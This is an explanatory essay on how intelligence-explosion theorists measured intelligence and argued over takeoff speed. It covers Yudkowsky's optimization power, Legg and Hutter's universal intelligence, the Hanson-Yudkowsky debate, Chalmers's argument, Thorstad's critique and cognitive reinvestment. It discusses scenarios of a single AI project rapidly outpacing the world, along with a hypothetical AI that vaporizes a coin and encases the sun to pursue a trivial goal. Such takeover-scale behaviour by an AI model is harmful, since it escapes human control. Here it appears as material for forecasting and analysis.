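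Yudkowsky later dismissed everything he wrote up to 2002, including *Staring into the Singularity* and his model of intelligence, efficiency and power. In 2013 he also withdrew the hardware argument. He recalled that at seventeen he used to ask what would happen when computers did the research on computing speed. He wrote of the intelligence explosion, "I no longer think that Moore's Law will play much of a role." He now expected better algorithms to matter more, and he thought an AI would spread to existing computers rather than wait for a factory to make new ones. He still considered a hard takeoff likely, but he no longer derived it from the doubling of computer speeds.

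## Intelligence redefined as optimization power

The arguments about runaway growth all depended on some quantity growing, but in 1998 nobody could say what it was. Yudkowsky's 1996 definition, which tied smartness to what a mind finds obvious, gave no unit for measuring it. Over the next ten years, he stopped describing smartness by what happens inside a mind and tried to measure what a mind brings about.

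### A system of interdependent parts

The first step was a theory of how minds work. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described intelligence as a system of interdependent parts, each with its own internal job. He compared them to the heart, which supplies oxygen rather than chasing prey, but without which the body stops working. He arranged the parts in five levels: code, sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts, and deliberation, in which thoughts follow one another toward a goal.

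He blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain everything a mind does. Researchers had tried one candidate after another, such as logic or parallel processing, and discarded each when it fell short. He thought they had even treated Lenat's EURISKO as a failed theory of intelligence, when they could have reused its self-modifying rules as a tool.

The paper also argues from biology that differences between people are minor. If an eye needed five genes, and each occurred independently in a fifth of the population, only one person in 3,125 would have a working eye. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species. Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to study the machinery that separates a human from an amoeba, rather than whatever makes one person slightly smarter than another.

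The theory helps someone who wants to build a mind, but it doesn't help a forecaster much, because it lists the parts of a mind without measuring intelligence. If two programs both had all five levels, the theory would give no way to tell which was more intelligent. The paper does roughly rank what a mind can do with its model of the world. From lowest to highest, the model can match what the mind senses, predict what it will sense next, help it choose between futures, or let it reason backward from a desired result to the actions that produce it. The highest ability is close to the definition of intelligence Yudkowsky adopted later. He counts this paper among his obsolete early work.

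### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

By 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a definition that separated what intelligence does from how it works. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he complained that the Turing test doesn't do this. He compared it to telling aircraft designers that anything indistinguishable from a bird must be able to fly, which is true but useless. He rejected IQ for a similar reason, and imagined the Wright brothers trying to build an aeroplane that scored well on a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon.

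His own proposal, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, takes three steps. Rank all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. Find the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Then take minus the logarithm of that fraction, to base 2:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

The result is in bits. With 1,024 equally likely outcomes, it comes out like this:

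| Outcome achieved | Fraction at least as good | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| 2nd best | 2/1,024 | 9 bits |
| 32nd best | 32/1,024 | 5 bits |
| 512th best | 512/1,024 | 1 bit |
| Worst | 1,024/1,024 | 0 bits |

Each extra bit means hitting a target half the size. A one-in-a-million result measures 19.9 bits. When outcomes are not equally likely, the fraction becomes the probability that something this good would have happened without an optimizer. Bits from independent tasks add up, so an agent that gets 2 bits on one and 3 on another has 5 in total.

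### Dividing by resources

Optimization power is not yet intelligence, because money produces it too. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Singularity Institute from 2011, explained the problem in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve far more of his goals, but he doubted that anyone would call him more intelligent. He therefore divided by the resources used:

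intelligence = optimization power ÷ resources used.

Yudkowsky had proposed this definition on 28 October 2008 in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. "Cross-domain" excludes specialists such as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. A person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted the definition in their 2012 paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*.

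Hanson immediately objected that simple division made little sense. He wanted a production function, which economists use to describe how output changes with each input. Yudkowsky largely conceded the point. He imagined one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Division gives both the same score, yet he thought the second was probably much better designed.

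Comparing each mind with blind guessing shows how much better the second one is. Finding an outcome worth *n* bits by random guessing takes about 2ⁿ tries on average, which is about a trillion for 40 bits. If each guess takes one operation, the first mind does no better than guessing. The second would have needed about 1.2 × 10²⁴ guesses, some 600 billion times as many operations as it used. Because bits are logarithmic and operations are not, the ratio of the two is a poor measure of the quality of a mind.

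Yudkowsky called dividing optimization power by resources "handwaving" and said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. He still wanted to account for resources because natural selection has produced some extremely improbable designs, and it would look as intelligent as human engineers if its billions of years of trials were ignored.

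It isn't always clear what counts as a resource, either. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined telling the village idiot the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, which would give him more optimization power than Einstein through a single piece of knowledge. If knowledge counts as a resource, then much of what people call intelligence becomes part of what optimization power is divided by, but if it doesn't, the village idiot would count as a genius under this definition.

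### Universal intelligence

Two computer scientists had already published a measure that averages over many tasks from the start. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began from psychologists' and AI researchers' definitions and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

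- **π** is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- **μ** is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any such history. A game, a puzzle or a simulated world can all be environments.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
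- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The program runs on an abstract general-purpose computer called the reference machine.
- **Υ(π)**, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. Legg and Hutter chose it to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but people would still consider 10 the intelligent answer.

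The following toy case has only three environments, with descriptions far shorter than real ones:

| Environment | Description | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat whatever paid last time | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alternate between two actions | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |

The chess program scores about 0.001 and the simple learner about 0.131. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, because Deep Blue cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer could run, is at the top of their scale. It considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the best expected reward.

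Shane Legg had ties to Yudkowsky's circle. He commented several times on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), which introduced the idea of an optimization process, and Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser both cited Legg's collection of 71 definitions of intelligence. In 2010 Legg spoke about measuring intelligence at the Singularity Summit and co-founded DeepMind.

### How the two measures differ

| | Yudkowsky's optimization power | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence |
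|---|---|---|
| Averages over | Nothing; it scores one outcome | All computable environments, weighted by simplicity |
| Holds fixed | The agent's preferences and the probabilities without the agent | The reference machine and the cap on total reward |
| Goals | The agent's own | Whatever each environment rewards |
| Resources | Divided out afterwards | Ignored |
| Exact calculation | Possible for small problems | Impossible |

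Yudkowsky wanted his definition of intelligence to cover many domains but never specified how to weight them, so only Legg and Hutter provided a formula for general ability.

They also separated intelligence from luck. In one of their examples, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player always answers "Yes", and the stranger then shoots anyone who does. A player too dim to notice the pattern might answer "No" and live. Yudkowsky's basic measure scores the actual outcome, so it gives the dim player more bits. He noted that, to handle such cases, someone who knows the agent's utilities and the likely consequences could score the plan instead.

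Legg and Hutter disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether a definition of intelligence should account for resources. They observed that a rat with human-level abilities would not be smarter than a person just because its brain was smaller. They regarded efficiency as important for engineers but not as part of what intelligence means. Their view fits ordinary usage better than Yudkowsky's approach of dividing optimization power by the resources used. But the cost of running a mind matters a great deal for takeoff, because it determines how many copies its makers can afford.

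Neither measure gives a practical test as it stands. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, and offered it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. Legg and Hutter's K cannot be computed even in principle, because no program can find the shortest description of everything. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness got around this by testing learning programs on a large random sample of environments. This gives usable scores, but only for programs simple enough to play thousands of tiny games.

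### What the bit count depends on

The agent that achieved the best of 1,024 outcomes would score differently if an observer counted the outcomes differently, even though it did exactly the same thing. Its original score was 10 bits. If the observer splits each of the other 1,023 outcomes into two versions, there are 2,047 outcomes and the agent scores about 11 bits. If the observer instead splits the best outcome into 16 equally good versions, 16 of 1,039 outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved, and the score drops to about 6 bits.

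Using probabilities instead of counts avoids this, since splitting an outcome also splits its probability. But the observer then has to know how likely each outcome was without the agent. *How to measure optimisation power* questions what "a million random tries" means outside a textbook problem. *Meaning and Agency*, a later LessWrong post, discusses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving him to the airport. To score the driver, Yudkowsky has to imagine the car turning at random at every junction, so he must ignore the driver's knowledge of the way but still use everything else he knows about the city. The post calls this baseline "rather artificial".

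The size of the search space causes a similar problem for Yudkowsky's measure. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, gave the example of searching for a short program that reproduces the human genome. Allowing programs of up to 10 gigabytes instead of 1 makes the search no harder, because a sensible searcher tries the short ones first. But under Yudkowsky's measure, finding the same program counts as about 72 billion more bits of optimization.

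A commenter called Toby found a case in which the easier task scores more bits of optimization power. One agent has to output ten million identical binary digits. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, even though a one-line program can do it. Another agent has to output ten million binary digits that play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so it scores fewer bits for what most people would call a much harder task. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because a person spots the short program without effort, and that someone guessing blindly would find it harder than the song. He is right, but this means that bits measure how rare a result is, while a forecaster usually wants to know how hard it was to achieve.

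Another reader described an AI whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a shell of machinery around the sun to power its search for any sign that it was tricked. A coin avoids heads half the time anyway, so this scores about 1 bit. An extremely powerful machine can therefore have a tiny score if its goal is easy to satisfy.

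### Whose preferences, and how strong

The measure also requires a preference ordering, and with the right ordering any outcome can look like a feat. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a one in 2³⁰ chance, so a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would have achieved 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky answered that an observer should assume a mind with a goal only if describing the goal takes fewer bits than the assumption saves in describing the outcome. "All heads" takes only a few bits to describe and accounts for 30. A random-looking sequence takes about 30 bits to describe, so assuming that somebody wanted it saves nothing. Even when the assumption saves bits, the observer should reject it if there is a simpler mechanical explanation, such as a coin with two heads.

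Yudkowsky ordered outcomes instead of using numerical utilities because the numbers cannot be compared between agents. Adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them by 5, doesn't change what it wants. But an ordering leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel worked out the consequences in *Optimisation Measures* (2023). In one of their examples, three outcomes are equally likely without the agent and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4.

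| Agent | What it achieves | Average utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | The middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
| Gambler | An even chance of the best or the worst | 2 | 0.79 |

The gambler does worse by its own standards but scores higher. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel listed properties a sensible measure should have, such as rising whenever average utility rises and equaling zero when nothing improves. They proved that any measure meeting all their mathematical requirements is just average utility, rescaled. A separate measure of "optimization" must therefore violate at least one requirement that sounds obvious.

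### Who chooses the simple worlds

Legg and Hutter's measure avoids most of these problems because the environments supply the goals and the rewards are numbers. Its weak point is the choice of reference machine. Switching machines changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. But even a 20-bit change can alter an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

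Suppose the reference machine in the toy example has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 2 bits to describe and the two simple games take 10 bits each. The chess program now scores 0.25 and the learner about 0.0007, so their order has reversed even though neither agent has changed. Redividing a quarrel into three quarrels reversed the order of the two minds in the earlier example in much the same way.

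Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking can change with the choice of reference machine. They expected little effect on highly intelligent machines as long as people chose simple reference machines, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to pick one. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is unbiased only if the choice is constrained. He also proved a "no free lunch" result for a finite version of the measure. Results of this kind generally show that all agents do equally well when every environment counts the same, so any differences in ranking would come entirely from the weights. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that, with a suitably chosen reference machine, any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

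Even with an agreed reference machine, giving simple environments the most weight is open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for this weighting. Forecasters have another reason to doubt it, because the environments that matter for takeoff include chip design, software engineering and politics, which all take long descriptions and so get almost no weight.

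### Whether to call it intelligence

Some readers of Overcoming Bias complained that Yudkowsky had given the word "intelligence" his own meaning. A commenter called Brian granted that "steering the future" might be a useful idea, but said that almost nobody else used the word that way. He wrote that finding money more useful than mud does not entitle anyone to call money "mud". Others answered that "intelligence" had no settled meaning. Brian thought people at least agreed on examples, and that they would not call a machine intelligent if its only goal was to make paperclips, but another reader said that he would.

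A different reader thought of intelligence as something inside the mind, with success as evidence of it. He imagined a machine that works out what its user wants and recommends a nearly perfect plan, but steers nothing itself. Judged by results, this machine would score nothing, and so would a brilliant AI with no connection to the outside world. In both cases the measure misses ability that would show up as soon as someone followed the machine's advice or connected the AI.

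Muehlhauser responded to complaints about the word "intelligence" by suggesting that people who disagreed about it describe what they meant without using the word, as players do in the party game Taboo. He was content to say "efficient cross-domain optimization" throughout. Yudkowsky had once lost patience with the word too, when the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued on a panel that no machine could be intelligent. Yudkowsky asked whether that included a program that rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology and flew off to Alpha Centauri.

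Replacing "intelligence" with "optimization power" settles the dispute over the word, provided that the person making the argument stops using it. Even then, the old meaning can return unnoticed. IQ scores, brain sizes and the gap between chimpanzees and people are all evidence about intelligence in some ordinary sense. A forecaster who has switched to optimization power has to show that they are evidence about that too.

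### What a forecaster gains

The redefinition avoids some philosophical objections to machine intelligence. Ned Block had described a machine that converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and John Searle had described a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules he doesn't understand. Both philosophers concluded that a system could behave intelligently without real intelligence. Legg and Hutter replied that if a machine solves a huge range of problems, they "simply do not care" how it does so. Consciousness likewise matters to their measure only if it affects performance. This seems right for forecasting takeoff, since a machine that designs better machines would have the same effect on the world whether or not it felt anything, though whether it could suffer is a separate and important question.

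Neither definition mentions people, so both can cover machines far above the human range, where IQ has no meaning. But neither scale has a mark for human level. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score and suspected that the score might not be much higher than that of some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. Anyone who wants to say when a takeoff starts therefore still has to compare machines with people.

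Counting bits can at least make arguments about research more precise. An engineer who builds four promising designs and keeps the best gets about 2 bits from the test. One writer on Overcoming Bias concluded that nearly all the optimization in engineering must come from the thinking beforehand, which would favour a very fast mind. A reader objected that this thinking depends on other people's countless earlier tests of melting points, tensile strength and air resistance. Nobody had counted how many of the bits came from thought and how many from experiments, though the split would affect the speed of a takeoff.

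Both measures also leave out the rate of growth. A forecaster can now put bits into the growth equation, but its constants are still unknown. Someone who learned that an AI had gone from 40 bits to 80 on some task would not know how long the next improvement would take. Yudkowsky and Hanson spent the last weeks of 2008 arguing about how fast such improvements would come.

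## Whether gains in intelligence pay for further gains

In the last weeks of 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about whether one AI project could improve its system so fast that it left everyone else behind. Yudkowsky thought this likely, on a timescale of hours or weeks, and called it "AI go FOOM". Hanson also expected very fast growth, but spread across an economy of competing firms. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts, with guest contributions from the economist James Miller and the researcher Carl Shulman. Much of the disagreement came from different ideas of what intelligence consists of.

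### A few deep insights or thousands of small ones

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the better tools to itself and use them to make even better ones, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would make such a plan believable, then turned to the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had apparently not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

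Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. Most tools, he argued, need a few key insights and "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He could not recall any small team that had suddenly gained power by using its tools to improve one another.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project was not recursive enough, because better tools did not improve the brains of the people using them. He thought an AI that found a better way to think could apply it to the next problem, including how to think better still. He called this "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its resources. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why AIs should build on their successes any faster than human teams with tools.

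Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mostly on design. A human brain has nearly the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is only three or four times larger, yet people went to the Moon, so he thought a few design changes could make an enormous difference. Hanson used "intelligence" to mean being good at a great many mental tasks, each of which needs its own tools and knowledge. In 2011 he parodied the opposing view in a post called "The Betterness Explosion", about a grand theory of betterness that would let its discoverer improve everything.

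Takeoff is local and fast if ability comes from a few insights, because the first project to find them can pull ahead and rivals cannot catch up by buying parts from one another. If ability is instead a large stock of tools and knowledge, each project has only a small part of it and must trade for the rest. Its gains then also enrich its suppliers, and competitors copy whatever works, so many firms share in the growth, which may still be quick.

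Hanson listed conditions that would let one competitor get far ahead. Quality might depend on a few crucial choices, early wins might make later wins easier, or competitors might be unable to find out how the leader did it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added recursivity and differences in design, so the two agreed on much of what to look for. If AI progress came in a few large lumps that competitors could not copy, that would be evidence against Hanson's view. Yudkowsky expected that AIs of different designs would have trouble exchanging skills, so an active trade in skills between them would be evidence against his view.

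### Two lessons from EURISKO

In 1981 Lenat's self-modifying program EURISKO designed a fleet that won the national tournament of a space-war game, and it won again the next year under changed rules. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. He believed it stalled because each improvement led to too few new ones.

Lenat concluded that EURISKO had too little knowledge. In 1984 he started Cyc, whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand in the hope that the system would one day have enough knowledge to learn by reading. Hanson agreed with him in a post called "I Heart Cyc", summarizing Lenat's lesson as "architecture is overrated". Yudkowsky answered that Cyc did not really know these facts, because its entries were only labels to it.

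EURISKO's failure fits both accounts, since nobody had tried the program with deeper insights or with far more knowledge. Cyc was a better test, because its staff had entered tens of millions of rules by the time Lenat died in 2023, and it still could not take over its own learning. That result counts against entering knowledge by hand, but Hanson's broader claim that an able system needs a great deal of knowledge does not depend on where the knowledge comes from.

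### Which past events count as precedents

Hanson relied most on economic history. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Farming therefore made growth about 280 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. Another jump in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

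He thought the most likely cause was brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain and run a working copy on a computer. This fits his view of ability, because the copy would have all of the person's skills without anyone having to understand how they work.

Hanson also observed that the winners' advantage over their competitors had shrunk with each of these transitions. Humans displaced their nearest relatives almost completely, whereas farming and industry left much smaller gaps between competitors. He thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily, partly because people shared more standards, and he expected the trend to continue.

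Yudkowsky thought Hanson had chosen the wrong precedents and that farming set "too low a standard". He counted two earlier takeovers of the world, by the first life and by human brains. Each involved a new way of producing designs, and the first to have it kept nearly all the benefit. A writer's choice of precedents depends largely on whether they define AI as a new kind of designer, like brains, or a new means of production, like factories, and there are only two or three precedents of either kind.

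Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson persuaded the other. When they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, the audience's vote moved from 45–40 for Yudkowsky to 33–32 for Hanson.

### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers set out Good's argument in steps, so that critics would have to say which step was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

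1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also has the condition "absent defeaters", where defeaters include disasters, unwillingness to build the machines, and active efforts to prevent their construction.

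Chalmers gave two reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster.

The second premise requires an extendible method, meaning one that engineers can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Machine learning is, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. AI companies have done both since 2020, with large effects, so this premise looks stronger than it did when Chalmers wrote.

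The third premise depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can design one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and if each new machine does the same, the 49th is over 100 times as intelligent as people. If each percentage gain is instead half the one before, intelligence levels off at about 21 per cent above the human level.

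Chalmers thought diminishing returns of this kind were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He answered that small differences in design ability already lead to large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

He also restated the argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires some ability G, such as programming, where an increase in G brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. It also requires an ability H that people care about, such as doing science, which rises if G rises far enough. If both exist and nothing stops the machines from using them, G explodes and H rises too.

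This version partly meets Hanson's objection that intelligence is a bundle, since gains in only one of the bundled abilities have to lead to further gains in that ability. Hanson could still reply that programming is itself a bundle of thousands of tools. A forecaster using this version must also check each ability separately, and Chalmers accepted that wisdom might not rise with the rest.

By 2012 Chalmers had 26 commentaries to answer. Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would reach the same point anyway. Chalmers replied that a rise of three points a decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he considered the key issue.

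One of the responses Chalmers found most interesting came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher would be someone whom people have taught to teach better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, but few people expect one. A teacher who is 10 per cent better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the pupils' brains limit how much they can improve. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form cannot establish the proportionality thesis for machines either.

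### Thinking faster and thinking better

Chalmers stipulated that greater speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent. Marcus Hutter, who devised the universal intelligence measure with Legg, examined this distinction in "Can Intelligence Explode?" (2012), one of the 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. He also asked who would notice an explosion in speed or in intelligence.

Hutter considered a society of minds that live inside a computer, along with everything around them. If the whole computer became a thousand times faster, nobody inside could tell, because their clocks would speed up too. They would find out only from contact with the outside, where a reply that takes a day would seem to take nearly three years. To people outside, events inside would go by too quickly to follow. Hutter also distinguished an outward explosion, in which the machines take over more matter, from an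 inward one, in which they make better use of the matter they have. Outsiders might see the start of an outward explosion, but they would be unlikely to observe the whole of either.

Chalmers was more hopeful that an explosion could be detected. He expected even an inward explosion to affect the outside world, and thought the minds inside would probably have some process that had not sped up to compare themselves with. Better algorithms might also feel different from within, whereas greater speed alone would not. But he agreed that the line between greater speed and greater intelligence is hard to draw. A being that did in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would be many levels beyond people, even if a person could have had each of its thoughts.

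In *Hutter on Singularity*, Hanson reported that Hutter was unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to faster, but was sure there was plenty of room for improvement overall. Intelligence has a ceiling on Legg and Hutter's measure, because the total reward in any environment is at most 1 and the weights on the environments sum to at most 1. Nobody knows how far below that ceiling people are. If they are close, a takeoff would consist mostly of greater speed and more copies of the AI, which could still change the world very quickly.

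### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argued against the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human average. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. But he considered the growth claim extraordinary and in need of extraordinary evidence, because very fast growth seldom lasts. In 1960, for example, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population data, and the curve reached infinity in November 2026. That month has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

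Thorstad gave four reasons to expect growth in AI to slow down:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to over forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by putting in 18 times as much research effort.
- **Bottlenecks.** If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.
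- **Physical limits.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new factories cost billions of dollars.
- **Weak returns on hardware.** The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

He then turned to the positive arguments. Turing is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so we can learn little from his case about the hundredth round of improvement. Using him as an example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of his contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

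Thorstad also criticised the model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where the rate at which intelligence grows equals the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that each further unit of intelligence requires. Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as a system improves, in which case intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. He appealed to Moore's law, supposing that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. Thorstad objected that the effort had not been constant and that computing capacity is not the same as intelligence.

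### Replies to Thorstad

Effective Altruism Forum readers discussed the paper in the comments on a summary by Riley Harris. One commenter pointed out that standard economic models already assume that ideas get harder to find, yet still predict accelerating growth if AI can do most kinds of work and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. A defender of the paper replied that it concerned a technological singularity, not an economic one, and that it never treated diminishing returns as decisive, only as one reason to demand a strong argument.

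The commenter's point applies to technology too, as Thorstad's own figure for chips illustrates. Between 1971 and 2014 chips doubled in capacity about 21 times, while the research needed per doubling rose 18-fold, or about 14 per cent each time. Human engineers do not become twice as fast when chips do, so the industry had to keep hiring. If the researchers were programs running on those chips, their speed would double each time while the work grew by 14 per cent. In Yudkowsky's 1996 example, such programs reach infinite speed after four years. If the difficulty of the research rose by 14 per cent per doubling, they would reach it only eight months later.

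That example leaves out factories and experiments, where Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies. Some commenters replied that intelligent researchers find ways around obstacles. A company short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. This answers the claim that a single bottleneck limits all progress, but substitutes are seldom perfect, and nobody in the exchange measured how good they are. Even Thorstad's own example allows a tenfold speed-up in research.

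Thorstad is right that Chalmers and Bostrom gave little evidence for growth through many orders of magnitude, but a forecast of a few fast years requires much less growth. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar conclusion. It calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but argues that self-improvement could credibly bring rapid changes in AI models' capabilities that matter for safety.

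### The reinvestment question

In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to restate his side of the debate with Hanson as a problem in economics. He asked what returns a mind gets on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent it becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* compares this self-improvement to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to k more, and the reaction could sustain itself only if k was at least 1.

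In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes because some neutrons came out only after a delay. With the same k and no delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,155 generations of neutrons in both cases (ln 2 / ln 1.0006), but each generation is much shorter without the delay. Takeoff speed likewise depends on how much further gain each gain in intelligence produces and on how long that further gain takes to arrive, which is a short time for new software and a long time for a new chip factory.

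Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Return on reinvestment | Reason to expect it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | k below 1 | Linear gains need exponentially more computing | Machines as clever as von Neumann cost more than they are worth |
| Combustion | k slightly above 1 | The world economy has grown this way for decades | Growth speeds up gradually and everywhere |
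| Explosion | k well above 1, with short delays | Evolution did not need ever more time to improve hominid minds | One system improves vastly before others can react |

He attributed roughly the second view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. To illustrate the fizzle, he supposed that w units of mental work return only log(w) units. If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is to base 2, the AI gets back 9.97 units. If it adds those to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets 9.98, and further rounds change almost nothing. The example assumes that work and return are measured in the same unit. A reader of an early version of the formula complained that nobody had said what that unit was.

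### What hominid brains can show

Yudkowsky's most original evidence came from fossils, which show that brains roughly tripled in size between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. In *New report*, his announcement of the work, he took this growth as a sign that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful, presumably because the wiring was improving, whereas people often take it as a direct measure of how much intelligence extra tissue adds. He reasoned that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should keep enlarging a brain only while the benefit of more tissue outweighs the extra energy it needs.

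A small model makes the reasoning clearer. Let a brain of volume s add a√s to an animal's reproductive success and cost cs, where a measures how well the brain uses its tissue. The difference is greatest at

s = (a / 2c)².

For the best brain size to triple, from 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres, a has to rise by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. On this account, much of the improvement was in software, and better software made a larger brain worthwhile. But brain size would also triple if a stayed fixed and the cost c fell by a factor of 1.7, perhaps because cooking gave people more energy from their food. Rivalry within groups could also have made cleverness more valuable without any change in how brains worked.

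Yudkowsky's other argument was about timing. *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to evolve into *Homo sapiens* as *Australopithecus* took to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which he thought was evidence against steeply diminishing returns. But he also thought selection for intelligence had probably grown stronger over this period. If so, later improvements could have been harder and still have evolved in the time they did.

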